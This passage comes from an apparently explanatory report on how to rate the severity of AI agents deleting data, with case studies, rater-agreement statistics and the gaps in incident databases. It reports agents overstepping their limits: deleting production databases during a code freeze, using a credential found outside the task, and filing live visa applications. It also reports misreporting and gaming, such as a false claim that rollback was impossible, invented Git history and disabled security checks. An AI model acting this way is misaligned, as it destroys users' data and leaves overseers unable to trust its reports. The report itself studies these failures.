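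The deletion is R3 because PocketOS needed Railway to restore the data. On Saturday, nobody outside Railway could have known whether it was R3 or R4, so the right entry then was "R3 if Railway holds a usable copy, otherwise R4". Articles published after the recovery still include Crane's statement that three months of reservations were gone.

The class also depends on which interface the agent used. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the older API that the agent called deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that API too. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so with the delay this would probably have been a short outage that PocketOS could have ended itself.

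Recovery took about two days, but some reports give shorter times. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's CEO, Jake Cooper, both put the restoration at 30 minutes. They counted from when the two of them got in touch, which leaves out the wait before the repair. Mallett describes a 30-hour outage, which is roughly how long after the deletion Crane wrote the post. By then, the rental businesses were already working from the old copy and the last three months of data had not yet been restored, so 30 hours matches neither the return of the service nor the return of the data. Leib also calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would cut a day from the recovery time, but according to Crane's post the deletion happened on Friday afternoon.

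It isn't clear why the repair took so long to start. Crane wrote that PocketOS had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes, and quoted Cooper's reply, but complained in the same post that Cooper had not responded publicly. After the recovery, Crane said that Cooper had stepped in quickly after finding out. These statements are hard to reconcile. Depending on when Cooper found out, Railway took either two days or 30 minutes to respond, but the rental businesses waited two days regardless.

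#### Whose credential was it?

Both companies say the agent used a Railway token, a long password for programs, that it found on PocketOS's side and that could delete anything in the account, but they describe this differently. Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Crane says the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task, and that PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses. When critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Smith (2026) says in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used an AWS key. This contradicts both companies, so a rater can disregard it unless better evidence turns up.

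They also disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane says every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or one environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

Whether someone gave the agent the token or the agent came across it doesn't change the severity, because the rental businesses lost the same records either way. It does affect the potential blast radius, because a trace of PocketOS's agent that listed only the credentials it had been issued would have missed this token.

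The realised blast radius included at least PocketOS, the rental businesses, and the customers at the counter on Saturday. Nobody has published a count of the businesses or customers affected. The residual loss is unclear despite the report of "all data recovered", because the businesses had been working on the three-month-old copy since Saturday, and any bookings they entered there had to be merged with the restored data. Neither company has described how the merge went.

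### Replit: did the rollback work?

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for software founders, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* that the user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, and that Replit's CEO confirmed the deletion. The deletion is therefore as certain as anything in these five cases, but the recovery is much less certain.

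According to a widely repeated report, the agent wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. Wang and colleagues describe the agent as having misreported its actions, which is consistent with the report but doesn't confirm it, because an agent could misreport what it did and still be right about what Replit could restore. The chat transcript would show what the agent wrote about rollback. To show that it was wrong, somebody would have to compare the restored database with an outside record, such as a mailing list or an earlier export. Until then, the entry for reversibility is "R1 if the rollback worked, otherwise R4", and the recovery time and residual loss are unknown.

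If the report is true, the agent's statement made the recovery slower but no less possible. It could also have caused more loss, because a user who believed the statement might start retyping records, and a later rollback would erase that work.

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the incident to test its cause. They gave agents running on current models either a repository whose software tests used the live database or a copy whose tests used a temporary one. The agents wiped the live rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 with the temporary one, though with only 15 sessions the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. This is good evidence that the shared database was the hazard and that the failure doesn't depend on 2025 models. The experiment doesn't help rate the failure's severity, because each run ends once a program has checked whether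 the rows survived.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: two losses known from two posts

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and within days two users wrote on X that its Sol model had deleted their data. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) relays both reports, which this section rates separately. The investor Matt Shumer said he had lost "almost all" of the files on a Mac, and the software engineer Bruno Lemos said he had lost an entire production database.

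OpenAI's explanation supports Shumer's report better than Lemos's. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the company acknowledged deletions in "a handful" of cases. It said they were more likely when a user had switched on full access and was running the agent without a sandbox or automatic review, and described how the model could then delete the home folder by mistake. That matches Shumer's almost empty Mac, but it doesn't explain Lemos's missing database unless the database was in the home folder. The AI Incident Database attributes Lemos's loss to a clean-up command instead. The size of that loss and the claim that it was a production database come from Lemos's own account.

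OpenAI's explanation also leaves out whether either user had a backup. The Decoder describes them as complaining about irreversibly deleted files, but people often believe that in the first hours after a deletion, and Crane's case shows how wrong they can be. A Mac comes with Time Machine, which copies files to another disk once the owner has set it up. If Shumer had done so, the loss was R1 and probably took an afternoon to restore. If not, it was most likely R4. Many hosting companies copy their customers' databases every night, so Lemos may have lost only a day's data. With or without backups, both deletions would probably be level 3 on OpenAI's own scale.

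The blast radius for Shumer is one person, plus anyone who was waiting for work on that Mac. For Lemos it is unknown, because a production database usually serves other people and nobody has reported who they were. The only public figure for how many users the home-folder fault affected in total is "a handful".

### Claude Opus 5: a partial recovery

The fourth case comes from a single Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* on the Russian security news site SecurityLab. A developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, with permission to run commands and fix problems by itself.

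The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases. One of Prisma's commands compares structures by emptying and rebuilding a scratch database, called a shadow database. The agent gave the command the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied that and rebuilt it from an out-of-date set of instructions.

All 22 tables lost their contents, including almost 130 records about software tools, 21 comparison configurations, and the site's user accounts, reviews and likes. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared because the old instructions didn't include them. The other 20 would have been present but empty. Anyone who checked by counting tables would have found 20 of 22 and concluded that most of the database had survived.

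A few minutes later, the agent stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. Admitting this was much better than falsely reporting success, and it let the developer start the repair early. The admission could not limit the damage, because the tables were already empty.

Backups and data that survived elsewhere brought back most of the content, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and fill it again. Antipov doesn't say how long this took or list what stayed missing. The user accounts and reviews are the most likely permanent losses. The developer could rewrite 130 tool descriptions, but only the original reviewers could replace their reviews. The missing data is R4, so the whole failure is classed as R4, although that greatly overstates what happened to the rest.

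Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says that agents keep wiping production databases and that Prisma 8 removes both the reset command and the shadow database. This makes the developer's account more plausible, but it isn't evidence that this site lost its data, and Madden was promoting the new version.

### The television season

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, weeks before its premiere. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The deletion wiped out hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' summary of the report, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire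 Season of Reality TV Show*, adds that the channel, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

TV4 says that no AI was involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the channel investigated and found human error, and that its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup. Tom's Hardware quotes TV4 as citing "the human factor". Given TV4's denial, that phrase probably doesn't refer to a person who gave an agent too much access.

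TV4's version is better supported because it comes from a named executive and an investigation, although TV4 was investigating a mishap in its own programme. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against their most detailed sources, and this was one of only two that the sources contradicted. The rater should still record the case, because the consequences are the same whether a person or an agent caused them, but should mark it as "probably not an agent failure".

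Both sides agree that the edit is gone, the backup failed and the raw footage survives. Lindqvist told *Aftonbladet* that "the raw material is there, so it's no problem", apart from the lost time. The edit is R4, the same class as the bicycle shop's orders, because no copy of it exists. But editors can cut this season again, while nobody could recreate those orders in full. The residual loss should therefore read "hundreds of days of editing and the November premiere", not "the season". A recovery drill would have exposed the failed backup before anyone needed it.

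The premiere has slipped by at least 40 days, from 22 November to 1 January. The actual recovery time is longer, since the deletion happened before *Aftonbladet* reported it on 14 October. Recovery had no end date when the reports came out, so this is a censored case in a survival curve. The failure harmed Mastiff and TV4, and viewers slightly. Nobody has reported which company is paying for the second edit.

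### Ranking by immediate loss, then by the full profile

The five cases give six ratings because the GPT-5.6 losses are rated separately. By immediate loss alone, PocketOS comes first, because it lost data that many other businesses needed to trade, along with every recent backup it could see. The television season is second. SaaStr and Lemos tie for third, since each lost a whole production database of unreported size. The loss of Shumer's files affected one person, and the Opus 5 case destroyed a hobby website.

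The second ranking uses the full profile. It is provisionally based on reports, taken at face value, that SaaStr's rollback worked and the two GPT-5.6 users got nothing back.

| Failure | Place by immediate loss | Place by full profile |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 1 | 2 |
| Television season | 2 | 1 |
| Lemos's database (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 3 (tied) | 3 |
| SaaStr's database (Replit) | 3 (tied) | 6 |
| Shumer's files (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5 | 4 |
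| Personal website (Claude Opus 5) | 6 | 5 |

PocketOS and the television season swap places because Railway restored the database and nobody could restore the edit. Neither failure is worse on every measure, since PocketOS's reached more outsiders, so the order depends on a money total. Suppose an editor costs $400 a day. "Hundreds of days" means at least 200, so the lost edit is worth at least $80,000. Suppose also that each rental business spent two extra staff days on emergency work at the same rate, or $800. The two failures then tie at 100 businesses. The television season ranks first on the assumption that PocketOS, a small company, has fewer customers than that, but a customer list of 150 businesses would reverse the order. These totals leave out the rental businesses' lost rentals and the television season's lost advertising.

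SaaStr falls from joint third to last because its rollback succeeded, and almost the only loss left was the time it took. Shumer's files and the Opus 5 website each move up a place only because SaaStr fell. The website stays below the files because its owner got most of the content back.

Lemos's database loss stays third, though its ranking has the weakest support of the six. If the loss was permanent, it is worse than PocketOS's on reversibility and recovery time. But PocketOS's loss caused documented trouble for rental businesses, while nobody has documented harm from Lemos's loss to anyone except Lemos. A more cautious rater could leave Lemos's loss unranked.

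### Which disputed facts would change a rating

The rollback at Replit has the largest effect on the ranking. If it failed, SaaStr's failure would change from R1 to R4 and rise from last place to level with Lemos's. Backups would move the two GPT-5.6 losses down the ranking. If Lemos had a backup from the night before, only the last day's changes would be R4, and the failure could drop to fifth or sixth. If Shumer had a current backup, that failure would become R1 and drop to the bottom with SaaStr's.

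The television season has the same profile and severity whether TV4 or *Aftonbladet*'s sources are right. If TV4 is right, the season does not count as an agent failure, and PocketOS is first on both rankings. If *Aftonbladet*'s sources are right, the season stays at the top.

PocketOS's ranking depends on what happened at the rental counters, and the credential doesn't affect it. Crane describes customers arriving and businesses without records, but doesn't mention anyone who went without a car. If even one person missed something that could not be rearranged, the rule that sets a minimum rating for permanent harm to outsiders would apply. PocketOS would then rank above the television season, whose losses fell mainly on the companies that made and commissioned it.

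The Opus 5 case stays fifth, although the same rule, applied mechanically, would put it at level 4 because strangers' reviews disappeared from a hobby website. The rule is meant for failures that leave somebody worse off, and losing a review on a small site barely does that. The case would rank much higher if the accounts had held something their owners needed, such as the only copy of their notes. The Reddit post is the only source, so the case would have to be dropped if the post turned out to be invented.

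The completed profiles are below, in order of date.

| Failure | Immediate loss | Reversibility | Realised blast radius | Recovery time | Residual loss | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr's database, Replit's agent, July 2025 | Production database | R1 if the rollback worked, otherwise R4 | SaaStr, possibly its users | Unknown | None if the rollback worked | Whether the rollback brought everything back, the number of records, who else was affected |
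| PocketOS, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | Production database and every recent backup the company could see | R3, restored by Railway | PocketOS, its rental businesses and their customers | Under about 30 hours to work from old data, about two days for the rest | No records reported lost, but a weekend of emergency work | Number of businesses and customers, the recovery point, what happened to bookings entered over the weekend |
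| Shumer's files, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Almost all files on a Mac | R1 with a current backup, otherwise most likely R4 | One person | Unknown | Unknown | Whether a backup existed; the extent of the loss rests on one user's post |
| Lemos's database, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Production database | R4 for anything not in a backup | Lemos, possibly the database's users | Unknown | Unknown | Whether a backup existed, who relied on the data; rests on one user's post |
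| Personal website, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Contents of all 22 tables | R4 for the part that stayed missing | The developer and the site's users | Minutes to detect, repair time unknown | Unspecified, probably some accounts and reviews | What stayed missing, the number of users; rests on one Reddit post |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, reported October 2026 | Finished edit of one season | R4 for the edit, but the footage survives | Mastiff, TV4 and viewers | Unfinished when reported, premiere delayed by at least 40 days | Hundreds of days of editing and the November premiere | Whether an agent was involved (TV4 says not), the date of the deletion, who pays for the new edit |

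## Checking a rating and reading the public record

Most of the profiles of the five deletions contain an unknown, and a rater may fill one with a guess without noticing. A second rater working alone will often guess differently, so comparing the two profiles reveals the guess.

### Two raters, one set of evidence

1. Collect the evidence, note the date on which the collection stopped, and give both raters the same documents.
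2. Have each rater complete the whole severity profile alone, without a suggested answer to lean on. (Waghmare and Sufi don't count their own review of reversibility labels as independent agreement for this reason.)
3. Have each rater write down the recovery path that the rating assumes, in a form somebody could check. "Railway keeps a copy at another site and can load it" is checkable, but "probably recoverable" isn't.
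4. Write "unknown" wherever the evidence doesn't settle a fact, and name whoever could settle it.
5. Compare the profiles, starting with the assumed recovery paths, and keep both originals.
6. If a missing fact would change the result, report a range and the fact it depends on.

Suppose two people rated the PocketOS failure on the Saturday, when Railway could not yet say whether it had a backup newer than the three-month-old copy. Suppose also that PocketOS served 50 rental businesses, that each spent $800 of staff time on the emergency, and that retyping three months of bookings would cost each another $4,000.

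| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed recovery path | Railway has a newer copy and can load it | No newer copy exists |
| Reversibility | R3 | R4 |
| Recovery time | Days | Never, for the last three months |
| Cost to the rental businesses | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| Level on the five-level money scale | 3 | 4 |

The raters can't settle the rating by discussion, because neither can look inside Railway's storage. The right entry is "level 3 if Railway holds a usable copy, level 4 if it doesn't". An average of $140,000 would be misleading, since one outcome costs less and the other costs more. It would also hide the one question worth asking Railway, which is whether it has a usable copy. The data was recovered on Sunday, which settled the rating at level 3.

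Unknowns that don't affect the severity, such as whether somebody gave the agent its token, need no range.

A range can also be given for a whole collection of records. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. Of the 380 records labelled as an agent's action, 33% involved realised harm. They then relabelled the doubtful records to make this share as low as possible, which gave 27%, and as high as possible, which gave 42%. The share stays within this range however the doubtful records are labelled, but the range doesn't show which value is most likely.

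### What agreement between raters proves

When two people rate the same failures, an agreement statistic measures how often their ratings match. Suppose they sort 20 failures into recoverable and permanent.

| | Rater 2: recoverable | Rater 2: permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: recoverable | 14 | 2 |
| Rater 1: permanent | 1 | 3 |

They agree on 17 of 20, or 85%. Some of that is luck, because both call most failures recoverable. Cohen's kappa allows for it:

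$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, 0.85, and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Rater 1 chose "recoverable" 80% of the time and Rater 2 chose it 75% of the time, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. Kappa is 0.20 / 0.35, or 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

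If both raters instead call 17 failures recoverable, Rater 1 alone calls one of the other three permanent, and Rater 2 alone calls the other two permanent, they still agree on 17 of 20. But kappa falls to −0.07, because they never agree that a particular failure is permanent. Kappa is also unstable when one label is this common, so a report should give the raw counts beside it.

Small samples make kappa imprecise. For the 20 failures in the table, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 for two raters who scored seven governance measures, with partial credit for near misses. Agreement on one more measure would have raised kappa to 0.87.

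Two raters can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and both be wrong. If they had read only Crane's Saturday post, both might have given a rating of R4, and Railway's restoration would have proved them wrong. Agreement shows that the raters read the evidence and the scale in the same way. Only the outcome or a recovery drill can show whether the data was recoverable.

Good agreement on one severity scale does not carry over to another. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people used a detailed rubric to score 25 threats to a payment system for AI agents, after practising on two examples. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92% of the time, though this figure is not corrected for chance. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports much lower agreement among three experts who judged AI responses about mental health. Only about 19% of the variation in their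 scores for severity of harm came from real differences between the responses. The experts held different principles about what an AI should do in such conversations, so more practice might not have helped.

Raters of agent failures can also disagree about principles, such as whether a lost review on a hobby website counts as permanent harm to an outsider. They should then report both ratings and the principle behind each.

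### 547 failures on a single scale

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) rated many failures with one score each. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues from the public repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which left 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
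|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | Deleting 3,000 lines of working code |
| 4, high | Severe harm that takes extensive manual work to recover from | Inventing a Git history to hide errors |
| 3, medium | Silent degradation | Commenting out security checks to get past failing tests |
| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | Unjustified restructuring |
| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | |

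Of the 547 failures, 150 were rated critical and 176 high, so 326, or 60%, were in the top two levels. Data loss occurred in 170 cases, degraded systems in 411 and security breaches in 101, with many failures in more than one group. "Data loss" here means that the agent deleted or corrupted something without permission, so the 170 cases may include some in which the owners later restored their files.

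Al Hasan and Biswas report high agreement on the type of failure, such as "destructive operation" or "deception", but give no agreement figure for the severity scores. Two annotators labelled 100 issues jointly as training, then coded sets of 30 and 39 issues alone, with kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 against the first author's labels. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for 31 production incidents, but those labels were causes, not severity scores. Whether two people would agree that a failure deserves a 5 rather than a 4 remains untested.

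That boundary is hard to judge because the scale combines the size of the loss with the chance of recovery. An agent that deletes one researcher's notes when no backup exists meets the definition of a 5. An outage that affects 40,000 people for three hours is at most a 4, because staff restored the service. The scale leaves out how many people a failure reached, and it counts time only as the manual work needed for recovery. A reader who sees a 5 knows that a rater thought something was permanently lost, but not whether it was a folder or a company's whole database.

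Whether an incident gets the top score also depends on when the user wrote the issue. PocketOS would have scored 5 on Saturday, based on Crane's post, and 4 on Sunday, after Railway restored the data. Few people update a GitHub issue to say their files were recovered.

### The bill that nobody noticed

One case rated critical in the study is a poor fit for the study's definition of critical. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services on Microsoft's Azure for a development dataset of only 35 megabytes. Without warning the developer, the agent chose a business-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated other services. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

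The harm was not immediate. The mistake cost about $13 on the first day and would have cost about $400 if the developer had noticed after a month. The harm was not clearly irreversible either, because the developer could delete the services at any time and Microsoft might refund some of the money. Almost all the severity came from the six months before anyone noticed, and the scale has no place to record that delay.

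A severity profile of this case would record an immediate loss close to nothing, at least one person affected, six months to detection, and a rating of R3 for the money if Microsoft might refund it. From this, a reader can see that a spending alert would have prevented nearly all the damage and that a backup would not have helped.

### Records, not victims

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry, published in September 2026, from 602 candidate events in 17 kinds of source, such as security advisories, court records and news reports. Merging duplicates left 487 records, 184 of which involved realised harm. The registry does not include overall severity ratings.

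That share, 38%, mostly reflects how the events became public. In 285 of the records, researchers reported a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those involved realised harm. The other 202 records are attacks and accidents in ordinary use, and 179 of those involved realised harm. Another 200 harmless demonstrations by researchers would have lowered the share to 27% without any change in what happened to users.

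The registry also counts each record once, regardless of how many people were affected. One record covers a research demonstration that led to more than 30,000 downloads, and another covers code that ran on 16 people's machines without their consent. The number of records therefore doesn't show the total blast radius.

The registry has fields for reversibility and the size of the financial loss, but Kumar and colleagues left them out of the analysis because too few sources reported them. Information on what happened to the safeguards is missing from 390 of the 487 records. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so the check was limited and there is no agreement statistic. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

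### What the public databases record

A rater who looks up a failure in a public database will usually learn what kind of harm it caused but little about the recovery.

The AI Incident Database links each incident to news reports, and some incidents also carry labels from a harm taxonomy written by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Two CSET annotators classified each of these incidents independently before a peer review, according to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*. The labels include the sector, the system's autonomy and whether the incident affected access to public services. CSET left the severity and spread of harm for future versions of its framework. It stopped annotating in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents, and the database's incident numbers have since passed 1,670.

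MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* gives severity scores to the same incidents. An automated tool assigns the scores in ten categories of harm, including property damage and financial loss. A property damage score shows how large the loss was but not whether anybody reversed it.

The OECD has a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news and a proposed standard form for reporting them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the form's 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The person filling it in must choose a severity, from "hazard" to "disaster", but may leave out the date, the number of people affected and anything done to repair the damage.

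| | Reach | Reversibility | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, CSET labels | Who was harmed, effect on public services | No field | No field |
| OECD monitor | Type of people or organisations affected | No field | No field |
| OECD reporting form | Number affected (optional) | No field, though "remediation" is an optional answer under actions taken | Date of first occurrence (optional), no end date |

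The form's "breadth of deployment" criterion describes how widely an organisation uses the AI system, so it is closer to the potential blast radius. An answer of "remediation" shows that somebody tried to repair the damage, but not that the repair worked.

The OECD monitor's entry on the GPT-5.6 deletions is typical. It lists the harm type as economic or property, the people affected as consumers and businesses, and the severity as "AI incident". An AI system wrote the summary and the explanation for including the case. The entry doesn't indicate whether Shumer or Lemos got their data back. The linked articles may include that information, so a rater should use a database entry to find the evidence.

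### What goes unreported

A deletion that staff reverse in ten minutes rarely becomes a news story or a GitHub issue. Suppose a database lists 39 deletions by agents, 30 of them (77%) permanent. Readers can't work out the true share of permanent deletions from this list without knowing how often people report each kind. If people report 30% of permanent losses and only 1% of recovered ones, the 39 entries come from 100 permanent losses and 900 recoveries, and the true share is 10%. If people report both kinds equally often, the true share is 77%.

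Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers over-represent visible, severe failures and probably miss those that companies resolve internally. Their 60% figure is therefore a share of reported failures. The 128 user reports of recovery attempts have the same weakness.

Serious failures can stay out of the record too. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies currently decide how, when and what to report. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website after the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The public knows about this nearly harmless failure because Anthropic chose to report it.

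The law doesn't reliably fill the gap. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Mistakes that nobody notices also go unreported. The Azure bill would be missing from the 547 if the developer had never looked at it.

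Since the missing cases include both mild and severe ones, a rater can't correct the public figures by simply scaling them down. The gaps also affect comparisons:

- **Over time.** In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, the number of failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July. That could mean worse agents, more users or more people filing issues. A failure rate would need the number of agent runs, which the data do not include.
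- **Between products.** Many of the 547 failures involve Claude Code, which Al Hasan and Biswas attribute to its popularity and busy issue tracker.
- **Between levels of autonomy.** In the registry, 54% of records about fully autonomous agents involved realised harm, against 8% for assistants. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which seldom have victims. For fully autonomous agents it was 26 of 59.

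Incident counts also match expert opinion poorly. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares expert and incident-based rankings of security risks in AI applications. Prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the AI reads, ranked first among experts but twelfth by incidents. Misinformation ranked thirteenth among experts and second by incidents. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. The experts may overrate prompt injection, or its victims may seldom notice or report it.

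The public record is much better evidence that a type of failure exists than of how common it is. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test begins with an attacker. The registry's 92 failures without an attacker show that those tests miss a real type of failure.

### The minimum report

Reports would be far more useful if they included a few more facts, most of which the person who made the repair already knows. The table lists the minimum a rater needs, filled in for the Azure case.

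| Needed for | What to write | The Azure case |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate loss | What the agent did, when, and what was missing or wrong when it finished | Set up oversized and duplicate services six months before the bill. Nothing was missing, but they cost about $400 a month |
| Reversibility | Time of the latest usable copy, who controls it and whether anyone has loaded it | No copy needed |
| Reversibility | Who can restore or compensate, and how | The developer can delete the services, and only Microsoft can refund the money |
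| Reversibility | Whether an outsider received or acted on the result | None reported |
| Blast radius | Systems, records and people affected, the cut-off date for the count, and the worst-affected person's loss | One developer known, who lost up to $2,370 |
| Recovery time | Times of first harm, detection, containment, service restored, data restored and people made whole, or "still open" | First harm on the first day, detection after six months, the rest unknown |
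| All | What stayed lost | Up to $2,370, less any refund |
| All | The source of each entry and the date of the rating | One GitHub issue, retold by Al Hasan and Biswas |

A rater can still use the Azure entry despite its gaps, because each gap is marked "unknown" and a single e-mail to the developer could fill most of them. A blank cell would be worse, since a reader could take it to mean "none".

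Perset and colleagues allow organisations to adapt the OECD form and make more of its criteria mandatory. A regulator or company could therefore add an end date and a question about who restored the data, and from what copy, without designing a new form. These two additions would cover much of what the form lacks.

When the facts about recovery change, the person who filed the report should add a second dated entry and leave the first as it was. Readers of a PocketOS report could then see what the company knew on the Saturday, when Crane was helping the rental businesses rebuild their bookings.
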